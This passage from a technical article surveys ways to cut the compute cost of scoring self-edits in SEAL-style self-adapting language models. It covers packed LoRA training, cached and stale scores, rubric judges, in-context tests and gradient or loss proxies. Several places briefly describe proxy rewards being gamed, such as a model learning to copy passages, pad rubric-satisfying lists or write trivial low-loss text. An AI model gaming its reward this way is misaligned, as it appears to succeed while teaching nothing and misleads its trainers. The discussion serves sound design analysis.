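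The study's goal also differs from SEAL's. Wang and colleagues want the dataset that performs best once the training settings are tuned for each one, whereas SEAL trains every SQuAD self-edit with the same fixed settings. A self-edit that would do well only at a different learning rate is therefore a poor choice for SEAL. In ARC, the learning rate is part of the self-edit, so replacing that rate with a very low one would remove some of what the reward is meant to measure.

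The small and large models in the study differed in size by a factor of roughly 6 to 14, and the largest had one billion weights. Qwen2.5-7B is about 15 times as large as Qwen2.5-0.5B. Wang and colleagues didn't examine how large the gap can be before the rankings stop matching. A 1.5-billion-weight student would be closer in size to the 7B model, but it has the same 28 layers as that model, so it might save even less time per step than the 0.5B student.

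## What work can be shared, cached or reused?

All 750 fine-tunes in a SEAL round on SQuAD start from the same seven billion frozen weights. Running several of them together can use less compute without changing what any of them learns. Reusing a self-edit's old score saves more because it avoids both fine-tuning and testing, but that score may be wrong for the current model.

### Training several candidates at once

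Suppose that five candidates train at the same time. Each candidate i has its own input and adapter, so the LoRA calculation at each layer becomes

yᵢ = Wxᵢ + (α/r)Bᵢ(Aᵢxᵢ)

The frozen matrix W is the same for all five candidates, so the GPU can multiply all five inputs by W in one operation, reading W from memory once instead of five times. It then adds each adapter's small correction. Each candidate has its own training text, error signal and optimiser state, so one candidate's text never affects another's adapter. The results match those of separate fine-tunes apart from tiny rounding differences.

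When five candidates are packed this way, each still takes a full step on one document, as SEAL's settings require. Raising the batch size to five would instead average five documents into one update for a single candidate, so its adapter would take fewer steps and end up different.

Packing SEAL's small steps together can save time, because reading the weights takes longer than the calculations. Packing five steps into one cuts the reading time from about 50 milliseconds to about 10.

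Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PLoRA*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B with an A100. Training one adapter on eight texts at a time took only 10% longer per step than training it on one. Training eight adapters on one text each took 3.6 times as long as training one, because ordinary software calculates the adapters' corrections one after another. This is still more than twice as fast as training the eight adapters in turn. They then wrote GPU code that calculates the corrections together, which made that calculation about 27 to 31 times faster with 32 adapters.

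In the full test, PLoRA trained 120 adapters with different settings on eight A100s. The comparison method ran eight separate fine-tunes at a time, one on each GPU. PLoRA finished 6.5 times faster with the 7B model, and GPU-hours fell by the same factor because both methods used all eight GPUs. At a batch size of 1, throughput rose by up to 12.8 times across the models tested. The gain was smaller with larger batches, which already use the GPU better.

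*LoRAFusion* (2025) reports much smaller gains. For Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, training four adapters together was on average 1.26 times as fast as the comparison methods. The two systems used different data and comparison methods, so their figures don't show which is better. Packing should help most when each job leaves the GPU underused, so it would probably help more with SEAL's one-sentence documents than with ARC's long grids.

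SEAL's hardware should have enough memory for packing. Thirty-two rank-32 adapters and the frozen 7B model take up about 57 gigabytes during training, which leaves about 23 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte H100 for the calculations.

Self-edits differ in length, so packed candidates finish at different times. If five candidates need 100, 150, 200, 250 and 400 steps, the group runs for 400 steps and uses an average of only 55% of its places. The software can fill an empty place with a candidate from any other passage, because every fine-tune in the round starts from the same weights. *tLoRA* (2026) handles a similar problem by regrouping adapters as jobs arrive and finish.

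A method that keeps each winning update has fewer candidates to pack together. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SCoL, in which a self-edit names up to ten layers of the model to train. The software scores ten candidates for a passage and keeps the best update in the weights before moving to the next passage, so only those ten share a starting point. They also share their training text, because a frozen SEAL-trained model writes the passage's implications once and every candidate trains on them.

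### Testing the adapted copies together

The same method works when the fine-tuned copies answer questions. Companies often serve many adapters on one base model. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how recent systems put requests for different adapters in one batch, do the base model's calculations together, and add each adapter's correction separately. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that the corrections can't join the shared matrix multiplication because the requests need different adapters. For one SQuAD passage, five candidates with three repeats each and five questions would give a batch of 75 short answers.

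Mixing adapters of different ranks in a batch can slow it down. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports up to twice the throughput when adapters are distributed across GPUs based on their ranks. SEAL's SQuAD adapters avoid the problem because they all have rank 32, but it could arise in the Carnegie Mellon project *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, where the model set the adapter ranks.

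Some faster serving methods would change the score. *LoRazor* (2026) stops using the adapter partway through an answer, so the base model generates the rest. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) lets base and adapted models share stored calculations for the start of a prompt, but it requires a special kind of adapter, which would change what the inner loop trains. It would also save little computation because SQuAD questions are so short.

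In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter model repeatedly writes programs that alter its own weights. Each program builds a low-rank edit directly, without fine-tuning. Seven copies of the model stay loaded in vLLM, which adds each candidate edit to them without reloading the model. The copies share the testing by dividing 500 mathematics problems between them, with four attempts at each.

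The software also tests the unedited model once per generation and compares all eight candidates with that result. Testing it again for every candidate would require 16 full tests instead of nine. Zhang and Li say that loading edits quickly makes the loop practical at this size, but they don't report how long the loop would take without quick loading.

SEAL can pick the best of five SQuAD candidates without measuring the unedited model's accuracy. A rule that rewards only improvements needs that accuracy as a baseline, but one measurement per passage can be reused for every candidate in the round. With 50 passages and five questions each, this adds 250 answers to the 3,750 already needed. The measurement has to be repeated whenever the outer loop changes the weights.

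### Shorter waits and fewer GPU-hours

Packing can reduce both the wait and the GPU-hours, while extra GPUs shorten only the wait. The table below applies PLoRA's 6.5-fold gain to the training part of SEAL's 28.8-second inner loop. It uses the same two guesses as before for how long training takes, 10 and 25 seconds.

| Arrangement for one SQuAD round | Time by the clock | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
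| As reported, two GPUs | 6 hours | 12 |
| Twenty GPUs, no packing | 36 minutes | 12 |
| Two GPUs, packing, 10 seconds of training per loop | 4.2 hours | 8.5 |
| Two GPUs, packing, 25 seconds of training per loop | 1.6 hours | 3.2 |
| Twenty GPUs, packing, 25 seconds of training per loop | 10 minutes | 3.2 |

The actual gain could be quite different because PLoRA's figure comes from other tasks and from A100s. Testing the copies in batches could also shorten the rest of the loop, which the table leaves unchanged. Even so, packing looks like the safest large saving for SEAL, since it doesn't require trusting a score that takes less compute to produce.

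Starting the next fine-tune while GPT-4.1 marks the previous answers would save GPU-hours too, by reducing idle time.

### What can be stored within a fine-tune?

As a text passes through the model, each layer produces numbers called activations, which become the next layer's input. Below the first layer with an adapter, the activations depend only on the text and the frozen weights, so they are the same in all ten epochs. The software could calculate them once and store them.

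When every layer has an adapter, only the model's initial representation of the text can be reused, and that takes very little work to calculate. Changing the first layer's adapter changes that layer's output, and therefore the input to every layer above it.

Training only the upper three-quarters of the layers would allow more outputs to be stored and reused. In a 28-layer model, the first seven layers would need one forward pass instead of ten. This would save only about 13% of the remaining arithmetic, because most of it is in the other 21 layers. Reusing the stored outputs gives the same result as recomputing them, but leaving seven layers untrained could change which candidate wins.

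SCoL allows more reuse because its candidates train different layers on the same text. If the lowest trained layer is 12 for one candidate and 15 for another, both can use the same stored activations from layer 11.

SCoL also stores the model's accuracy on each passage, measured just after the model learned it. The reward later penalises any fall from this level. The stored accuracy can't go out of date, because the reward compares the current model with the model at that earlier point. SCoL still has to measure the current model's accuracy afresh for every candidate. With ten candidates for each of 50 passages, and a test on every passage seen so far, this takes 12,750 passage tests per round.

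### Storing finished scores

If the model writes the same self-edit twice for the same input, the software can look up the first score instead of running the inner loop again. ARC self-edits could plausibly repeat, because their four augmentation switches and two error-counting options allow only

2⁴ × 2 = 32 combinations

before the learning rate and the number of epochs. If the model chose evenly among those 32, its 15 candidates for a puzzle would include about 12 different ones, and stored scores would save three runs. With three learning rates and four epoch counts to choose from as well, there would be 384 combinations and only about 0.3 repeats per puzzle.

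Models rarely choose all combinations equally often, though. If the model picked one combination half the time, at least six of the 15 runs would usually be repeats. Zweiger and colleagues don't report how often their ARC candidates repeated, so we don't know how much compute reusing scores would save. A stored score could also be reused only for the same puzzle, since settings that solve one puzzle may fail on another.

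Reusing a score for an identical self-edit can make training noisier, though it doesn't bias the result. Suppose some settings succeed half the time, depending on the random seed, and the model chooses them three times. Three separate runs would usually produce one or two successes. Reusing the first run's score gives either three or none, and ARC's outer loop trains on every success. Using some of the saved time to rerun the most frequently chosen settings would reduce this noise.

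A model can start repeating self-edits often, even when millions are possible. SCoL's format allows about 25 million lists of layers in a 28-layer model. In early experiments, Wang, Gupta and colleagues found that training on the best candidates, as ReST-EM does, quickly made the model repeat a few lists. They switched to a method that learns from pairs of better and worse candidates, partly to preserve variety. Before the switch, reusing stored scores would have saved many runs, but only because the model was producing few new lists.

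Free text almost never repeats exactly. If two 200-token lists had an 80% chance of agreeing at each token, they would match completely about 4 times in 10²⁰. Exact repeats remain rare even when the instructions converge. In the Carnegie Mellon project, the five templates became nearly identical, but the model still wrote new training text from them for each passage.

The software could instead reuse the score of the most similar earlier text. That score would be a proxy, so someone would need to check how closely it matches the true score. For example, two self-edits about the invented bridge might differ only in whether they give its opening year as 1932 or 1923. Most similarity measures would treat them as near copies, even though one would teach the model a wrong answer. A reward predictor trained on stored scores might learn to detect such differences.

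### Why do old scores go stale?

A self-edit's score in SEAL depends on the weights on which it was tested. Zweiger and colleagues treat the score as a reinforcement learning reward, which depends on a state and an action. The action is the self-edit, and the state is the passage and the current weights θ, although the model is given only the passage when it generates the self-edit. Updating the weights changes the state, so the old reward may not apply even to the same passage and self-edit. SEAL therefore generates and scores new candidates with the current model in every round.

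The outer loop trains the model on winning self-edits, which contain facts from their passages. If the next round uses the same passages, a self-edit that mainly teaches those facts may improve the model less than before.

Reinforcement learning has a standard correction for old data, called importance weighting. It multiplies each old reward by how much more or less likely the new model is to write that text:

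w = p_new(SE | C) / p_old(SE | C)

This works when the reward itself stays the same. A correct answer to a mathematics problem is correct whichever model wrote it, so the only thing to adjust is how often the new model would give it. For self-edits, the weighted average of old rewards becomes

E_old[w × r(SE, τ, θ_old)] = E_new[r(SE, τ, θ_old)]

The right-hand side uses the new model's choice of self-edits but the old model's rewards. Training requires E_new[r(SE, τ, θ_new)].

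In a hypothetical case with two possible self-edits, A and B, the old model writes each half the time, and the new model writes A 75% of the time.

| | Self-edit A | Self-edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the old weights | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Score on the new weights | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Importance weight | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Importance weighting estimates the new model's average reward as 0.70, but the true value is 0.525. It also ranks A above B, although B is now better. More old data would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 0.525.

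SEAL only ranks the candidates for each SQuAD passage, so staleness matters there only when it changes their order. None of the self-edit experiments described here measures how often that happens.

The Carnegie Mellon archive shows the risk of reusing scores from another model. Cheong and colleagues started it with SEAL's published accuracies, including 49.3% for the long list of implications, but SEAL had used a different model and had also trained it on the original passage. The ordinary implications template started at about half its SEAL accuracy under the new conditions, so the long version might also have done much worse. But the published figure stayed in the archive, and no new template beat it. The same two templates remained at the top throughout, and the model kept imitating them.

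### Using old scores to choose what to test

Old scores can still help decide which candidates to test. For an ARC puzzle, the software could skip settings that failed repeatedly in the previous round and run the inner loop on the rest. Skipping five of 15 candidates would save a third of the runs. The outer loop would learn only from the new scores.

If a candidate's outdated score is too high, the mistake wastes only one run because the fresh test corrects it, but if the score is too low, the candidate never gets a fresh test and the error can last for the rest of training. Testing a random tenth of the rejected candidates would show how often outdated scores cause wrong rejections, though it would use up some of the compute saved.

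On SQuAD, the software could retest the best old self-edits for a passage alongside new ones. The new scores would replace their outdated rewards, and importance weighting could then account for an earlier model having written the old ones. This would help only if passages recur between rounds, as they did in the Carnegie Mellon work.

Zhang and Li use old results more cautiously. Their model can read the programs and scores from earlier generations when it writes a new edit, but every new edit gets its own test. An outdated score might lead the model to try a poor idea, but that score isn't used to decide whether to accept the edit.

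No published self-edit experiment appears to have measured how much time reusing stored scores saves or how much accuracy it loses. A first check would be to rescore SEAL's round-one candidates for 25 passages on the round-two model and see how much their ranking changes. This would take 375 inner loops, or 6 GPU-hours. Rescoring them on the round-one model would take another 6 GPU-hours and show how much of the change comes from chance.

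## Can a self-edit be scored without fine-tuning on it?

Packing and caching reduce the compute each fine-tune takes, but a SEAL round on SQuAD still requires 750 fine-tunes. A proxy reward could avoid them. For example, a judge model could grade the self-edit's text, the unchanged model could answer the questions with the self-edit in its prompt, or software could calculate which way the self-edit would move the weights. SEAL could also keep the fine-tune and use less compute on the test by measuring how probable the correct answers have become instead of generating and marking answers.

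The table compares the work for one round, with 50 passages, five candidates per passage and five questions per passage.

| Reward | Fine-tunes | Answers generated | Judge calls | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 750 | 3,750 | 3,750 | – |
| Rubric | 0 | 0 | 250 | – |
| Self-edit in the prompt | 0 | 1,250 | 1,250 | – |
| Gradient agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 gradients |
| Loss after fine-tuning | 750 | 0 | 0 | 3,750 answer probabilities |

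Most evidence on these rewards comes from chatbot training and data selection, so it only indirectly supports using them on self-edits.

### Grading the text against a rubric

With a rubric reward, a judge model reads the self-edit and decides whether it meets each criterion on a list. The score is the weighted share of criteria met:

s = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the text meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to score answers to medical and scientific questions. The table applies the formula to two invented self-edits about the bridge from the earlier example.

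| Criterion | Weight | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement agrees with the passage | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| The text includes the passage's names and dates | 3 | Yes | No |
| The text states each main fact in more than one way | 3 | No | Yes |
| Each line makes sense on its own | 2 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 7/12 = 0.58 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

The last criterion is there because SEAL trains on each line separately. A line such as "It opened in 1932" doesn't name the bridge, so it may teach the model very little.

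Candidate B wins, but if names and dates had a weight of 6, candidate A would win by 0.67 to 0.60. The person writing the rubric has to choose these weights, and can only find out which choice is better by running some inner loops.

Grading self-edits directly would remove the fine-tunes and take 250 judge calls per round, compared with the 3,750 SEAL already makes to mark answers. Each call would have a longer input, since it must include the passage, the self-edit and the rubric. If a call took three seconds and ten ran at once, scoring a round would take 75 seconds instead of about six hours.

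Larger projects can require a million or more judge calls. Rezaei and colleagues trained models with GRPO, using 16 answers per prompt in each of five epochs. If one call covers the whole rubric, that makes 80 judge calls per prompt, or about 1.0 million calls for 12,519 medical prompts and 1.6 million for 19,806 science prompts. Slow replies, rate limits and failed calls can also delay training. Even so, fine-tuning and testing a model on each of a million self-edits would take about 48,000 GPU-hours at SEAL's average speed.

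A small judge could further reduce the compute needed. In *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, one model writes separate criteria for each question, and a frozen judge with as few as 0.6 billion weights applies them. The model that writes the criteria receives a reward of 1 if they lead the judge to rank the better of two answers first, and 0 otherwise. For self-edits, each pair could be two candidates for the same passage from past inner loops, where one clearly scored higher. The criteria would then reflect what had helped in training, though this would be close to training a reward predictor.

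Zweiger and colleagues don't report a test of a rubric reward in their June 2025 paper. In the two rubric projects, the judge grades answers, which is easier than grading self-edits because the judge has access to everything that makes an answer good or bad. A self-edit's value also depends on what the model has already learned and how it responds to training, and the judge has no access to either. For example, before reinforcement learning, question-and-answer format gave the lowest accuracy of the five formats that SEAL's researchers tried, though a sensible person might give it extra credit because the SQuAD test consists of questions.

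Length is the most likely source of error. A longer text has more chances to meet each criterion, and Rezaei and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models trained with a judge began writing much longer answers. They also cite research in which models learned to score higher with the judge used in training but not with other judges. With self-edits, the outer loop might reward long lists that meet every criterion once but teach none of the facts well.

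Rezaei and colleagues propose removing the judge from training. They found models scored 31 to 46 percentage points higher when the rubric was in the prompt. Their method therefore gives the rubric to a frozen copy of the model and trains another copy, without the rubric, to match the frozen copy's word-by-word predictions. The table shows the average improvement over the original models.

| | Medical | Science |
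|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a judge | +5.9 points | +4.5 points |
| Training without a judge | +6.1 points | +4.9 points |

The differences between the methods are too small to show that either is better, and with a stronger judge, GRPO did better in some settings. But the other method used only one answer per prompt in each epoch and made no judge calls during training.

For self-edits, it may be even simpler to put the rubric in the prompt. Each medical question has its own rubric, which a user wouldn't supply, so the model has to learn to answer without it. A rubric for self-edits could be the same for every passage, so it could stay in the prompt permanently. The gain from SEAL's "long list" prompt shows that better instructions can help a lot. Tests of a rubric reward should therefore include a comparison with a model that only has the rubric in its prompt.

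### Testing the model with the self-edit in its prompt

The unchanged model can also answer the SQuAD questions with the self-edit's implications in its prompt, and the reward is the share of questions it answers correctly. The prompt has to leave out the original passage, or the model could find the answers there whatever the self-edit contained.

This takes very little compute. Under the same assumptions as before, an H100 takes about 0.02 seconds to read 500 tokens and about a tenth of a second to generate short answers in a batch. The 250 candidates in a round would need about half a minute of GPU time, plus grading time. Repeats with different training seeds are unnecessary because there is no training.

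The idea depends on in-context learning, a model's ability to use information or examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it in place of fine-tuning to choose training data. The paper's method, TMAP, starts with several ratings of each available example, for qualities such as correctness, difficulty and length. A set of weights combines these ratings into one score, and the highest-scoring examples become the training set.

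To find good weights, TMAP tests each set without fine-tuning a model on the selected data. It places high-scoring examples in the unchanged model's prompt, in five groups of three, and averages the model's accuracy across the groups. Averaging helps because the order of examples in a prompt can affect the answers. Bayesian optimisation, a search method, then uses the results so far to propose new weights. It starts with five random sets and tries 200 more, so the in-context test replaces 205 fine-tunes.

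TMAP also reduces the number of test questions. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It groups questions with similar values and keeps the one nearest the centre of each group. It then combines the weighted results on those questions with predictions for the rest. This would help little with a SQuAD passage, which has only five questions, but more with long agent tasks, where a single question can take minutes.

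The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, after real fine-tuning on the chosen data. The selection methods used 30% of the training set.

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 79.1% | 72.1% |
| Everything | 58.6% | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| Random selection | 50.8% | 75.3% | 61.5% |
| Best rival selection method | 52.8% | 78.8% | 62.7% |
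| TMAP | 55.4% | 79.0% | 66.0% |

TMAP beat every rival selection method on all three models, both on this test and on two others. But in five of the nine comparisons, it beat the best rival by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The results also don't isolate the effect of the in-context test, because TMAP combines ratings that several rivals use alone.

Fine-tuning made two of the three models worse at GSM8K. TMAP's selection did the least damage, but Qwen still scored about the same as it would have with no training, and Llama scored six points lower. An in-context test can't detect this damage because it never changes the weights. For SEAL, it would also miss a learning rate high enough to ruin the model.

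Song and colleagues want the in-context test to rank datasets in the same order as fine-tuning would, rather than predict their exact accuracy. They report that performance followed the same trends as in fine-tuning when they varied the number of examples in the prompt. This is encouraging for comparing large datasets chosen in different ways, but SEAL has to rank five texts that the same model wrote about the same passage, which is harder.

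### Why would reading and training favour different self-edits?

SEAL's results suggest a serious problem with the in-context test. Qwen2.5-7B answers SQuAD questions reliably when the passage is in its prompt, so a self-edit that copied the passage would score close to the maximum. But when Zweiger and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the passage alone, accuracy rose by less than one point. An outer loop that used in-context scores could train the model to copy the passage.

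A sentence can help a model answer a wider range of questions when it is in the prompt than when the model has been fine-tuned on it. Suppose the passage says, "The bridge opened in 1932, after eight years of work, and replaced a ferry." A model with this sentence in its prompt can look up the year, however someone words the question. Fine-tuning on the sentence makes "1932" more likely after "The bridge opened in", but not necessarily after "In what year could people first drive across the river?"

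Training on several rewrites of the same fact gives the model more ways to recall it. That may be why SEAL's rewriting request did so well before any reinforcement learning, although the rewrites mostly repeat information from the passage. A model that only reads the rewrites in its context gains almost nothing from seeing a fact for the third time, so an in-context test would undervalue the repetition that seems to help training.

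The mismatch may matter less for TMAP's mathematics examples, which demonstrate a way of solving problems. A model can pick up a similar method from a prompt or from fine-tuning. A SQuAD self-edit, however, has to make the model remember particular names and dates when the text is no longer in the prompt.

The in-context test doesn't work for ARC, because a model can't apply a learning rate by reading it. Every candidate self-edit would probably score zero, as prompting without fine-tuning did.

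On SQuAD, the test could still help reject bad candidates. If a self-edit wrongly gives the bridge's opening year as 1923, a model that relies on it will answer incorrectly. If the self-edit leaves out most of the passage's facts, the model will also miss questions about those facts. The software could test all five candidates in context, discard the worst two and run the inner loop on the rest. This would avoid 40% of the fine-tunes, or 4.8 of the 12 GPU-hours in a round.

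That saving is worthwhile only if the in-context test rarely discards the best candidate. A set of rewrites that covers half the passage thoroughly might fail the test and still be the best training text, especially because SEAL adds the passage to every candidate. Copying needs a separate check. For example, the software could reject any candidate that shares most of its long phrases with the passage, then use the in-context score only to find missing or false facts.

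### Comparing gradients

A gradient lists how much a loss would change with a small increase in each weight. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to lower the loss. A self-edit should be useful if the update it produces also lowers the model's loss on the test answers.

Let L_e be the loss on the self-edit and L_t the loss on the test answers. Their gradients at the current weights θ are g_e and g_t. One training step with learning rate η gives

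θ′ = θ − ηg_e

For a very small step, the new test loss is approximately

L_t(θ′) ≈ L_t(θ) + g_t · (θ′ − θ) = L_t(θ) − η(g_t · g_e)

The test loss therefore falls by about η(g_t · g_e). The dot product g_t · g_e multiplies the two gradients' values for each weight and adds the results. Because the learning rate η is the same for every SQuAD candidate, the software can rank candidates by the dot product alone.

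A model with only two weights, x and y, shows how this works. Suppose that both start at zero and that the test loss is

L_t = (x − 2)² + (y − 1)²

The test loss starts at 5 and would reach zero at x = 2, y = 1. Two self-edits, P and Q, have these training losses:

L_P = ½[(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²]

L_Q = ½[(x − 3)² + (y + 1)²]

At the starting weights, the gradients are g_t = (−4, −2), g_P = (−1, −1) and g_Q = (−3, 1). The dot products are

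g_t · g_P = (−4)(−1) + (−2)(−1) = 6

g_t · g_Q = (−4)(−3) + (−2)(1) = 10

With a learning rate of 0.01, the formula predicts that one step on P will reduce the test loss by 0.06 and one step on Q by 0.10, so Q looks better. The actual reductions are 0.0598 and 0.099, within about 1% of the predictions.

Training for longer changes the result because it moves the weights closer to the point where the self-edit's loss is lowest, which is (1, 1) for P and (3, −1) for Q.

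| Distance covered towards that point | Test loss with P | Test loss with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10% | 4.42 | 4.10 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Q does better at first because it moves x quickly in the right direction. But it also moves y the wrong way and eventually pushes x too far, so the entire improvement disappears. P ends up much better despite its smaller dot product. A lower learning rate wouldn't fix this if training took enough extra steps to reach the same point.

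SEAL's SQuAD fine-tune runs for ten epochs at a high learning rate, so by the end the model may be able to reproduce much of the self-edit. A calculation made before the first step can't show how useful the later steps will be.

LoRA makes the first step even less typical. B starts at zero, which makes A's gradient zero at that step, so the dot product covers only B and depends partly on A's random starting values. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale each weight's update, while the formula applies to updates that follow the raw gradient.

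The calculation would still take much less compute than a full score. All candidates for a passage share one test gradient, so a round needs 50 test gradients and 250 self-edit gradients. Each self-edit gradient takes one forward and one backward pass over the text, about a tenth of the arithmetic in ten epochs of fine-tuning. The calculation also avoids the 200 small sequential steps that probably account for much of SEAL's time. At 40% of an H100's full speed, the arithmetic for the 250 gradients would take about ten seconds.

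Gradients can also show which lines of a self-edit help. The self-edit's gradient is the sum of its lines' gradients, so its dot product is the sum of their dot products. If 18 lines had positive dot products and two had large negative ones, the software could flag those two, which can't be identified from the full score.

Large gradients can distort the ranking. Text to which the model assigns low probability tends to produce a large gradient, which can give a high dot product even if much of the update is unhelpful. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so it measures only how well their directions agree. It gives 0.95 for P and 0.71 for Q, which matches their order after full training. But it can also be high for a self-edit that points in the right direction and teaches the model almost nothing.

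Another risk is that a false self-edit could score well. A self-edit that gives the bridge's opening year as 1923 might have a positive dot product with the correct answer, because early training could make the model more likely to answer with some year from the early twentieth century. The wrong last two digits might matter only after the model had learned the general form of the answer.

One way to predict the effects of later training steps is to calculate the gradients at several points during training. In the two-weight example, Q's dot product has fallen to zero halfway along its path, while P's is still 2. But doing this for every self-edit would require fine-tuning on each one. A compromise would be to fine-tune once on each original passage, save the adapter at a few points, and calculate every candidate's gradient at those points. That would take 50 fine-tunes per round instead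 of 750, but the saved adapters would only approximate the weights that each candidate's own training would produce.

Data-selection researchers already use related techniques called influence methods, which estimate how a training example would affect a model's results. *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* (Jha, Gupta and Nandi, 2025) mentions LESS, a system that stores gradients to estimate each example's contribution, and notes that it requires a lot of compute. A SEAL round needs only about 300 gradients of short texts, so the computation should be easier to manage than for a large training set.

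The pretraining system SynPro and *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* already use signals like these to train models that write data. But SynPro combines influence with other rewards, and pretraining doesn't involve ten passes over one short passage, so we can't tell from SynPro's results how well influence alone would rank five self-edits.

### Measuring loss instead of accuracy

After fine-tuning on a self-edit, the software could calculate the probability that the model gives to each reference answer. For Q questions, the average loss is

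L = −(1/Q) Σ ln p(answer | question)

where p is the probability of the whole answer. This requires one forward pass over the questions and answers, with no generated text and no calls to GPT-4.1.

The direct saving may be small, because generating and grading the answers takes 0.5 to 5.5 seconds of the 28.8-second inner loop by the earlier estimates. The larger benefit could be more precise scores. Suppose two fine-tuned copies of the model each answer four of the five questions correctly and miss the bridge's opening year. One gives the correct answer, "1932", a probability of 0.45, and the other gives it 0.05. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but their losses on that question are 0.80 and 3.00, and the software could use this difference to break the tie.

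Loss can also put candidates in the wrong order. Suppose copy X gives four correct answers a probability of 0.6 each and the fifth a probability of 0.0001. Copy Y gives all five correct answers a probability of 0.3, but on every question it prefers a wrong answer. Y has the lower average loss, even though X prefers the correct answer on four of the five questions.

| | Accuracy | Average loss | Average loss with a limit of 3 per question |
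|---|---|---|---|
| Copy X | 80% | 2.25 | 1.01 |
| Copy Y | 0% | 1.20 | 1.20 |

One extremely improbable answer makes X look worse than Y. Limiting the loss on each question corrects the order in this case, but someone would have to choose the limit. Differences in wording also make the loss less reliable. If the reference answer is "a ferry" and the model would say "the ferry service", GPT-4.1 can mark the model's answer correct even though the exact reference wording has a low probability.

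Jha and colleagues directly compare accuracy and loss as rewards, though for choosing existing training examples rather than writing new ones. They divide a dataset into groups of similar examples, usually 64. A search method or reinforcement learning agent then builds a training set by choosing groups. To calculate the reward, the software trains a small model on the selected examples and measures its accuracy or loss on validation data, or its loss on the training examples. A larger model trains on the final selection.

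All three rewards involve fine-tuning the small model. The loss rewards take less time to compute because they use only a sample from each group, while the accuracy reward requires many more training steps and a full evaluation.

The comparison used GooglePlay, a sentiment-classification dataset with five labels. The larger model had 1.5 billion weights and trained on one-sixteenth of the data. The "list" search records the groups it has chosen, while the "summary" search records the average and spread of their text representations. In the final two rows, all the examples in a group have the same label.

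| Small model and search | Accuracy reward | Validation-loss reward | Training-loss reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights, list | 68.4% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| 600 million weights, summary | 62.6% | 59.4% | 63.8% |
| 125 million weights, list | 65.5% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 125 million weights, summary | 65.0% | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| 125 million weights, single-label groups, list | 61.4% | 46.2% | 46.9% |
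| 125 million weights, single-label groups, summary | 55.4% | 46.8% | 56.3% |

The accuracy reward gave the best result in four of the six cases, and validation loss never beat it. In the third row the two were almost equal, so someone short of compute could reasonably have used validation loss there. In the fifth row, using validation loss lowered the result by 15 percentage points. The test set has 5,000 examples, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, although that doesn't include random variation in the search.

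Jha and colleagues recommend validation loss with the list search because it takes much less time than the accuracy reward. They also say it correlates much better with final performance than training loss does. The table gives this claim mixed support because training loss produced the higher final accuracy in four of the six cases.

SEAL has more to gain from scoring candidates by loss than this comparison suggests. Accuracy can show small differences between candidates on a large validation set, but many candidates will tie when there are only five questions. The loss on the answers might separate the tied candidates, even if accuracy is the better measure when there are enough questions.

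Training loss would be a much riskier reward for self-edits than for choosing between existing examples, as Jha and colleagues use it, because their agent can't change what the examples say. A model that writes its own training text could get a low training loss with short, repetitive sentences that are easy to predict but teach it nothing, such as "The bridge is a bridge."

A text's loss can be calculated without fine-tuning, using the probabilities the unchanged model assigns to its tokens. Jha and colleagues include two simple selection methods based on the small model's loss, one choosing the 5% of examples with the highest loss and the other the 5% with the lowest. The table compares the larger model's accuracy after training on these examples with its accuracy after training on a random 5%.

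| Examples chosen | ANLI, inference | GooglePlay, sentiment | MetaHate, hate speech | MMLU, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.2% | 58.3% | 72.6% | 40.9% |
| Highest loss | 57.4% | 21.9% | 84.0% | 37.3% |
| Lowest loss | 57.1% | 22.6% | 77.8% | 23.0% |

Both methods did better than random selection on ANLI and MetaHate but worse than it on the other two datasets. Their GooglePlay results are close to the 20% a model would get by guessing evenly among the five labels. Surprise alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful a text will be. A self-edit could have a high loss because it contains new facts, but also because its facts are wrong or its writing makes no sense.

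The most promising use of loss is to reduce the number of repeats. If the loss from one run ranked candidates as well as SEAL's average accuracy over three, a round would need 250 inner loops instead of 750, saving about 8 GPU-hours. A researcher could check this during an ordinary SEAL round by recording the answer probabilities in every run. They could then test whether the loss or the accuracy from one run better predicts which candidate has the highest accuracy in the other two.

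## Can a network learn to predict the score or the weight update?

SEAL uses each inner-loop score once, to choose a winner, but the scores could also serve as training data. After enough inner loops, a network called a reward predictor might learn to estimate a new self-edit's score from its text. Most candidates would then need no fine-tuning or testing.

A hypernetwork is a network that produces weights for another network. In this case, it would read a text once and produce a LoRA adapter for the language model, which removes the need to fine-tune. The software would still load the adapter and test the model on the passage's questions.

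No one appears to have tested either kind of network as a reward for self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues fine-tuned a model for every reward, and so did the Carnegie Mellon team in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*. That team's 750 scored self-edits per round would have been useful data for training a predictor. The evidence on both networks comes from other tasks.

### Training a reward predictor

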